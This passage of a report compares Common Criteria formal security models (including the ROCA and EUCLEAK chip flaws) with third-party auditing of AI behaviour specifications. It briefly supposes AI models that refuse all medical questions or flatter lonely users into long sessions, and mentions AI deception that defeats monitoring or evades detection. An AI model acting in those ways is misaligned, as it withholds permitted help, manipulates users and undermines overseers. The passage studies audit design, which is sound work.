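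Some developers checked their code against a formal model or specification even though the standard does not require it. Rockwell Collins matched its model of INTEGRITY-178B to the C code action by action, and the Navy team spent almost half its time checking that the code conformed to the specification. Because this work is optional, a buyer cannot assume that it was done for every product with a formal model.

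Proofs about code would still leave the choice of property to the same people.

### Who pays the laboratory

Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products itself, at taxpayers' expense. Anderson reports that an evaluation could take two or three years, by which time the products were usually one or two generations old. *ITSEC* required vendors to pay for evaluations, partly to save public money, and the Common Criteria kept this requirement.

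Anderson calls the change "a pernicious innovation" because a vendor can look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. The threat of losing its licence is supposed to keep a laboratory honest, but in 2001 Anderson saw no workable way for an outsider with solid evidence of incompetence to have a laboratory removed.

In 2007, Anderson and colleagues found that PIN entry devices were insecure despite having Visa's approval and a Common Criteria evaluation. The laboratory had passed the devices even though their protection profile set a requirement that no device could meet. Visa refused to withdraw its certification. The British government replied that the matter was not its problem because nobody had registered the evaluation with it.

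Anderson also describes an arrangement with better incentives, in which NASA hires a competitor of the developer to examine some critical systems and pays it according to how many bugs it finds. A laboratory working for a developer has the opposite incentive, because each serious finding delays its client's certificate.

None of Anderson's cases concerns a formal policy model, and he acknowledges that people tend to call him in only when something has gone wrong. Governments are also more closely involved at the highest evaluation levels. The NSA's own testers attacked INTEGRITY-178B, and the French certification body made the final decision on whether a model was good enough.

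The developer pays the laboratory, which is a particular problem when the laboratory has to judge the choice of policy. A laboratory that finds a broken proof can cite the requirement the developer has missed. Under version 3.1, it could cite no requirement if it thought the developer had modelled the wrong policy, and raising the objection could mean months of extra work for its client.

### ROCA: a flaw outside the model

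The M7892 B11, a security chip from the German company Infineon, is a test case for these arguments because public documents list what its formal model covers. BSI (2015) certified the chip at EAL6+ in November 2015, and the evidence included a formal security policy model. The optional software included version 1.02.013 of Infineon's RSA library. RSA is a method of encryption and digital signature whose private key depends on two large secret prime numbers and whose public key contains their product.

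A flaw called ROCA became public in October 2017. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017), a version of Infineon's RSA library produced keys from too small a range of possibilities. For keys of up to about 2,048 bits, an attacker with only the public key could feasibly recover the two primes, and with them the private key, without physical access to the chip.

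Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* attributes the mathematical weakness in the function to a shortcut called "Fast Prime", which the company used where time was limited. Infineon adds that BSI had certified the function and that nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification.

Was key generation in the formal model? Infineon's *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite* (2015) shows that it was not. The target has 26 security requirements, counting each cryptographic function separately, and the model had to address 16 of them:

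| Group of requirements | In the target | Addressed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory access control | 5 | 5 |
| Stored data, internal transfers, information flow, physical attack, faults, test functions and identification data | 11 | 11 |
| Encryption, signatures, hashing and key generation | 8 | 0 |
| Random numbers and self-tests | 2 | 0 |

The flaw was therefore outside the modelled policy, as version 3.1 allowed and as critics of partial modelling would expect.

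A complete model might not have helped, though. For RSA key generation, the security target refers to a section of a published standard that defines the parts of a private key and the equations they must satisfy. A key with the ROCA flaw satisfies those equations. Under CC:2022, the developer would have to include key generation in the model, but could still prove only that every key consists of two primes with the right arithmetic relations. An evaluator would have to notice that the proof did not exclude predictable primes.

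The security target's explanatory text includes the right requirement in ordinary language, that keys must be unique with very high probability and have "a certain cryptographic strength". Formalising that sentence would have forced someone to ask how many different primes the shortcut could produce. This is the strongest argument for modelling key generation, but it depends on the modeller treating the sentence as a requirement.

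The rest of the evaluation did not catch the flaw either. BSI (2017) re-certified the chip at EAL6+ shortly before ROCA became public. It noted, citing a provision of German law, that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. Infineon was right that BSI had certified the library, but the certificate gave less assurance about the library's mathematics than a buyer might have assumed.

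According to sec-certs, the same library was in an Infineon chip certified at EAL5+, a level that does not require a formal model. This is the closest thing to a comparison between levels, but it is little evidence of the value of models, because both chips contained the flawed software and at least one model that could have covered it did not.

### EUCLEAK: a leak that the policy prohibited

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published an attack on Infineon chips called EUCLEAK. It concerns ECDSA, a widely used method of digital signature. To sign a message, the chip chooses a fresh secret number k and calculates

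s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here d is the private key, h is derived from the message, r and s form the signature, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

d = (sk − h)r⁻¹ mod n

The time Infineon's software took to calculate the inverse, k⁻¹, depended on the secret values involved. An attacker with physical access to the chip could measure these differences in time, work out k and copy the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at high levels.

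The attack used chips from Infineon's SLE 78 family. Roche's *EUCLEAK* quotes Infineon describing the family as suitable for certification up to EAL6+. The M7892 very probably had the flaw too, since Infineon supplied its ECDSA library during the same period. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some BSI-certified products were affected and needed re-certification with updated software.

Unlike ROCA, this flaw was not clearly outside the model. BSI's 2015 report says the M7892's security policy includes keeping keys confidential during elliptic-curve calculations such as those in ECDSA. The model did not have to cover the ECDSA function, but it did have to cover information flow and the protection of data moving inside the chip. A general rule against leaking keys would belong there.

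Infineon has not published the model, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with leaks. The model may have treated each calculation as a single step with no duration, as models of separation kernels usually do. Or Infineon may have assumed that an observer learns nothing useful, much as Siemens did for encryption in 1999. In either case, the proof could be correct and the chip could still leak its key. The model may instead have included timing but contained a mistake, though this seems less likely.

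BSI had also confirmed, based on penetration tests, that the chip resisted attackers with high attack potential, so EUCLEAK was at least as much a failure of testing as of modelling.

| | ROCA | EUCLEAK |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The chip generated predictable keys | The time of a calculation revealed a secret |
| Formal model for the affected product | Yes, for the M7892 | Yes, if the M7892 was affected, as is very probable |
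| Inside the modelled policy? | No | The function was outside, but the ban on leaks was at least partly inside |
| Would a proof about the code have found it? | Only with a property about the unpredictability of keys | Only with a model of time |

Neither flaw was in memory access control, the only policy named in Infineon's list. This is weak evidence in favour of formal models, because two flaws are too few to show a pattern and an attacker who can already obtain the private key has little reason to attack the memory protection.

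Infineon later changed what it claimed for the chip. BSI (2018) recertified it at EAL6+ in January 2018, with a new version of the RSA library as an alternative to the old one. Infineon's *M7892 B11 Security Target Lite* (2024) lists RSA key generation only for a still newer version. A customer who orders the old library must import RSA keys. This is a legitimate repair, which a developer can make by claiming less in the security target.

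The list of requirements that the model must address was the same in 2024 as in 2015. The company had not added any cryptographic functions to the list, despite two serious flaws in its cryptographic software.

TÜV Informationstechnik carried out the 2015, 2017 and 2018 evaluations for Infineon and reused earlier results. This saves money and does not suggest dishonesty. But people who have accepted a model once are less likely to ask what it leaves out, and outside researchers, rather than the laboratory, found EUCLEAK.

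### What the models cost

The few published figures for modelling are not directly comparable, because the teams counted different kinds of work:

| Project | Size | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens chip, 1999 | Not comparable (hardware) | About two months, a tenth of the evaluation effort |
| Navy kernel, 2006 to 2008 | About 3,000 lines | Eleven weeks for the specification, the proof and the check of the code |
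| IBM Caernarvon, 1998 to 2007 | About 47,000 statements | Formal modelling was one of six nearly equal parts of the project |
| seL4 kernel, 2009 | About 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years for a proof that reaches the code |

At Siemens and IBM, the model was a fairly small part of the total work. IBM's Caernarvon project also required design, programming, testing, documentation, and the analysis of vulnerabilities and covert channels. Toll and colleagues spent several more person-years on tools because they could not buy suitable ones for a smart card processor. Six organisations, including BSI and an evaluation laboratory, needed legal agreements before they could share technical details.

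The seL4 team published the best-known cost comparison in 2009. The team cited an industry rule of thumb that certification at EAL6 costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for its kernel. Its own proof took 20 person-years, about nine of which went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

The comparison is less favourable to seL4 than it looks, because the rule of thumb covers a whole certification, including documents, tests and laboratory fees, while the 20 person-years cover only a proof. The seL4 team also had an interest in making traditional certification look expensive. The same rule gives a cost of $30 million for the Navy's kernel, and eleven weeks of specification and proof would account for a tiny fraction of that.

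Anderson also reports that the database company Oracle claimed, in a marketing campaign after September 2001, that each of its 14 security evaluations represented an extra million dollars of investment. Oracle had an incentive to quote a high number in its advertising, and the campaign lost momentum after several people broke the products.

These figures are all more than 15 years old, and better proof tools have probably made the mathematics less work since then. But the European certification bodies still cited effort as the reason for their temporary exception in 2024.

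### Why the United States turned away

The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate retired the Separation Kernel Protection Profile in 2011, the same year INTEGRITY-178B received its second certificate. The profile had contained a warning since 2007 that conformance is not enough to trust a larger system, so that warning does not explain what changed by 2011.

NIAP's second report on the kernel may partly explain why NIAP withdrew the profile. The report's new warnings, about the cache and the PCI bus, both concern the hardware around the kernel, where neither the proof nor the profile could give much assurance. This explanation is an inference from the documents, and NIAP did not give either warning as a reason.

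The withdrawal was also part of a wider change at NIAP, which now evaluates products only against protection profiles it has approved. These profiles prescribe specific checks for one type of technology instead of a general assurance level. NIAP says it wants requirements to be achievable, repeatable and testable. The INTEGRITY-178B evaluation did poorly by that standard, because another laboratory could not easily have repeated SAIC's improvised method.

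NIAP's reasons concern the consistency of evaluations and the limits of certifying one component, not whether formal models improve security.

International recognition of certificates also narrowed. According to BSI's 2015 report, countries in the worldwide arrangement used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL4. A new agreement in September 2014, which the United States also signed, lowered the limit to EAL2 for products without an internationally agreed protection profile. Other signatories recognised the M7892's 2015 certificate up to EAL4, under transitional rules, but its 2018 certificate only up to EAL2.

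The formal model was above the limit in both cases, so an American agency never had to take it into account. In Europe, a separate agreement provides for recognition of every part of an EAL6 evaluation for smart cards and similar devices. A chip maker that pays for a formal model can therefore use the result in several European countries, but an operating system maker does not have this advantage.

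### Where evaluations take place now

Recent EAL6 evaluations are concentrated in Europe and in the smart card and chip industry. At least five certificates from 2025 are at EAL6+, three from ANSSI in France and two from BSI in Germany. None of the five is at EAL7. Both German certificates are for Infineon products, including one that sec-certs lists as BSI-DSZ-CC-1252-2025.

Some of the developers are from outside Europe; sec-certs also lists a Samsung product that ANSSI certified at EAL6+ in 2023. Eurosmart's new protection profile for security chips is the clearest sign for 2026 that the industry expects to continue.

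## What carries over to third-party review of AI specifications?

Most formal security policy models now come from makers of chips and smart cards, but AI developers also write two kinds of specification that someone else may have to judge. A formal safety property is a mathematical statement about what an AI system must never do or cause, which someone then tries to prove. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes in ordinary language how a laboratory's models should act.

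The most ambitious plan for formal safety properties is guaranteed safe AI, which a group of researchers proposed in 2024. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. This resembles a formal security policy model, with the world model in place of the features and the safety specification in place of the properties. But features describe a product the developer designed, while a world model may have to describe a hospital, a power grid or the people who use the system.

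Researchers write most formal safety properties themselves or have an AI model draft them, and no certification body reviews the result. Laboratories also write their own behaviour specifications, which no outside body has to approve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. These groups mostly test what models can do, not whether a laboratory has specified the right behaviour.

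### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise is based on an accord that they signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
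2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord had no dates until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

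None of these accounts mentions a specification of either kind. An auditor judging whether alignment controls work still needs a description of aligned behaviour, and presumably the company will supply it. The auditor would then be in much the same position as a laboratory under version 3.1 of the Common Criteria, which gave laboratories no criterion for objecting to the developer's list of policies. This is an inference from the published wording, and individual contracts may give auditors more freedom. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so a company could let its auditor criticise the draft.

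### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. The levels draw on practice in other industries and, at the top, on the verification of arms control treaties. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss | Feasible |
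|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | During 2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

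Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

An AAL, like an EAL, measures the depth of checking. An auditor at AAL-4 could be almost certain that a company follows its safety policy, even if the policy is poor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. If a company claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", verifying the claim is of little use. They therefore want auditors to assess companies against laws and good industry practice as well as the companies' own claims. But they report that nobody has yet produced generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

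### A list that the auditor writes

In France, the evaluator wrote an ideal list of properties and compared it with the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that AI auditors choose their own metrics and criteria for success, and suggest that auditors register their evaluation plans before they know the results.

Their proposal concerns audits in general. Applying it to a behaviour specification is a fairly direct inference from the French procedure. Before reading the laboratory's specification, the auditor would list the situations that a specification should address. The list could start from the four categories of risk in *Frontier AI Auditing*: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An auditor who had listed addiction would notice if the specification had no guidance for a chatbot whose user cannot stop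 talking to it.

The auditor could also ask other people what belongs on the list. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, 2026) presents a prototype assurance process that includes an interview protocol for each stakeholder of an AI system.

For formal properties, it is hard to find a source for the list. Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can say whether a formal specification is correct. Suppose a user wants a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may mean 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, without any number that appeared twice. A developer can write an exact formula for either reading and prove that a program satisfies it.

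A tool called TiCoder finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, shows the user a possible result and asks whether it is right. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged AI-written code 84 percent of the time with the tool, compared with 40 percent without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement is large for a few yes-or-no questions.

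Researchers can also formalize the same description in different languages and look for disagreements between the versions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that such disagreements can reveal plausible alternative readings, but that whoever wrote the requirement, or the user, has to choose between them.

Both methods depend on disagreement between the AI-written versions. If every version contains the same misunderstanding, there is nothing to ask the user about. An auditor's separate list might still expose the mistake.

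### Someone to settle the scope

*SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's review of failures in Common Criteria evaluations, explains how a vendor can narrow an evaluation without making a false statement. For example, if the vendor declares that a company directory outside the product handles authentication, authentication becomes an assumption and the laboratory does not test it. Each such decision may be reasonable, but Patel warns that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

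AI developers could make similar omissions. A laboratory might say that its business customers are responsible for whatever they build with its model, and a researcher might leave users out of a world model. In French Common Criteria evaluations, the certification body decided whether such an omission was acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation when a company and its auditor disagree about access, and a process such as arbitration for disputes over findings. They also recommend a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, with government-approved standards. Giving that body the final say on what a behaviour specification must cover would go further than their proposal. That idea is an inference from French practice.

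Arbitration would also be more controversial than in France, because some of the questions, such as whether a chatbot should tell users its opinion on abortion, are not technical ones like whether a smart card's model should include code loading. An arbitrator could more easily require a laboratory to address such a question than tell it what the answer should be. For a formal safety property, the natural arbitrator is whoever will rely on the system. The NSA filled this role when it decided how the Navy's encryption device should be verified.

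An arbitrator needs enough expertise to disagree with the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts.

### Wrong answers that a specification should reject

CEM:2022 mentions planting errors only as a way to test proof tools. Researchers who study AI-written specifications plant errors to test the specification itself, so this practice has the most direct evidence.

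Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. To measure completeness, a tester changes a correct result and checks whether the specification rejects the changed version.

*SpecRL* (2026) illustrates this with a function that should return the largest number in a list. A weak specification requires only that the input list have more than one element and that the result not be negative. In an invented example, the list is 3, 8, 5, so the correct result is 8. If the tester plants the wrong results 7, 9 and -1, the specification rejects only -1 and scores one out of three. It is also unsound, because it rejects the correct result, -2, for the list -4, -2. It accepts any result for a list with one element.

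In *SpecRL*, an AI model chooses the wrong results and aims for likely weak points, such as numbers that are off by one. Other researchers plant errors in the program instead:

- *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes up to five faulty versions of each program. Most of the changes are simple, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and an AI model suggests others only when necessary.
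- *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) combines a proof tool, which checks soundness for all inputs, with faulty programs written by ChatGPT, which test completeness.

Such tests have caught mistakes that experts missed. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two lists share. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3, but an empty result also satisfies the specification. A program that always returns nothing would therefore meet every condition and, like System Z, be useless. The fix was to require that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Across the whole evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copying errors had made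 inconsistent.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also warns that the tests can count against a good specification when a task has several right answers. For example, if the task is to return any even number from the list 2, 4, changing the result from 2 to 4 leaves it correct. When a specification rejects a faulty program, the tester learns only that it rejects at least one of that program's wrong results. These studies also mostly concern short programs whose correct results are easy to agree on.

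Some researchers already apply the idea to AI safety. *Containment Verification* (2026) requires a specification to pass tests for emptiness and for planted modelling errors before the final proof attempt.

Planting errors is harder with a behaviour specification, because nobody can run a document written in ordinary language, but researchers can test models against its claims. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports confirmed counterexamples to six of nine claims about refusing harmful requests, although the models refused more than 95 percent of the original test prompts. These results are evidence about whether models follow the rules, but not about whether the rules are good.

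Reviewers could imitate System Z to test the rules themselves. They would describe a model that they consider plainly bad, then look for a sentence in the document that it violates. One model might refuse every question about medicine, and another might flatter lonely users into talking to it for six hours a day. If no sentence rules out the behaviour, the document has a gap.

Auditors could use real models in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safeguards, to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. An auditor could also run the company's own compliance tests on such a variant. If the variant passes, the tests are too weak. Both suggestions are inferences from the security record.

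### Assumptions and their justification

DCSSI required developers to justify every unproved statement used in a proof. In guaranteed safe AI, most of these statements would be in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review citing 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe. Errors can enter through observations, memory or feedback, lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

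*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that people can also analyse formally. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error from simplifying the world. A developer can justify a measured error more easily than a bare assumption, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Some proposals for AI audits already include this practice. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) adds 16 properties to OSCAL, a standard format for security records. Developers can use these to record the risk behind each check and why a threshold is defensible.

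Behaviour specifications also contain assumptions. Suppose a document tells a model to believe a business customer who says that all its users are doctors. The rule is sensible only if such customers usually tell the truth or someone checks their claims. Following DCSSI's example, the laboratory would state which of these assumptions it relies on and why. No source proposes this for behaviour specifications, but it would require little extra work.

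### Publication

Alves-Foss and Taylor could find weaknesses in the GWV policy because it had been published. Anyone can likewise criticise a published AI behaviour specification, whereas outsiders cannot read the formal model of Infineon's chip. But publishing the rules may not be enough. The critics of GWV had to ask its authors what a "step" was, and an AI laboratory would similarly have to explain how it interprets the main terms in its specification.

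The criteria that reviewers use also matter. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called on the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models so that Congress could consider it when writing legislation. Auditors have a good reason to keep their test questions secret, though. Brundage and colleagues want companies not to train on these questions, because a model that has seen them may pass without being safe. A laboratory can still publish its policy while an auditor keeps the test questions secret.

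### Where the comparison fails

A Common Criteria evaluator compares the formal model with the functional specification of the product's interfaces. A language model's main interface accepts almost any text, and its developer did not program the responses individually and cannot specify the response to every input. Tests can sample this behaviour, but there is no document that an evaluator could compare with a formal model.

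The conventional software around an AI model is easier to specify than the model itself. A separation kernel restricts programs without anyone having to know what they do, and developers could restrict an AI agent's access to files and networks in the same way. The Common Criteria methods should therefore carry over better to this software than to the model.

Many of the words in AI safety policies also lack agreed definitions. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (June 2026) counts mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it ensures that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The definition includes probability and magnitude, but two honest evaluators could still disagree about how to weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of disaster. The Siemens team had trouble defining "unauthorised" for a single chip, and "harm" has to cover far more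 situations.

Evaluations can also be slow, and their conclusions can go out of date. INTEGRITY-178B received its certificate more than three years after Green Hills announced the evaluation. Patel describes a certificate as a snapshot of one version in one configuration, and lists AI-enabled systems among the open problems for the Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

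Speed matters less for reviewing a specification than for testing a model, because an AI laboratory can use the same behaviour specification for several models. A careful review may therefore remain useful after the first model is obsolete. Chip makers already reuse their formal security policy models across products. In both cases, reviewers may stop questioning a document once it is reused.

### Critics of formal guarantees and their opponents

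Some critics doubt that formal guarantees for advanced AI are practical. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and considers the gap between each and the next a substantial difficulty. The INTEGRITY-178B evaluation had trouble at both ends of this sequence, because its theorem did not specify which flows were permitted and its model omitted a circuit board.

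Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that DNA synthesis machines have no formal guarantee that they cannot produce smallpox, and that drones have no proof that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be very valuable, so Dickson would expect several to exist if they were remotely practical.

A supporter of formal methods, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts most of its specific points but draws a different conclusion. They expect much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both critics. In a comment on that reply, someone who co-wrote the original proposal says that a 1979 article arguing against formal methods set computer science back by decades.

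The supporters have a good case that proofs will take less work. Lahiri reports that one AI-assisted system verified nearly all the functions in 11 software modules. This weakens Dickson's argument, because the lack of past examples may partly reflect how much work proofs used to take. But the successful proofs concern software, not physical effects like those in Dickson's examples. Someone who knows biology would have to define which DNA sequences are dangerous before anyone could prove that a DNA machine never makes them.

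Another commenter on the reply asks how to write a safety specification that prevents an AI from exploiting human psychology. Lahiri's tests for soundness and completeness suggest starting with a collection of conversations that people have judged acceptable or manipulative. A specification that accepted the manipulative ones would fail. But the judges would first have to agree on where persuasion becomes manipulation.
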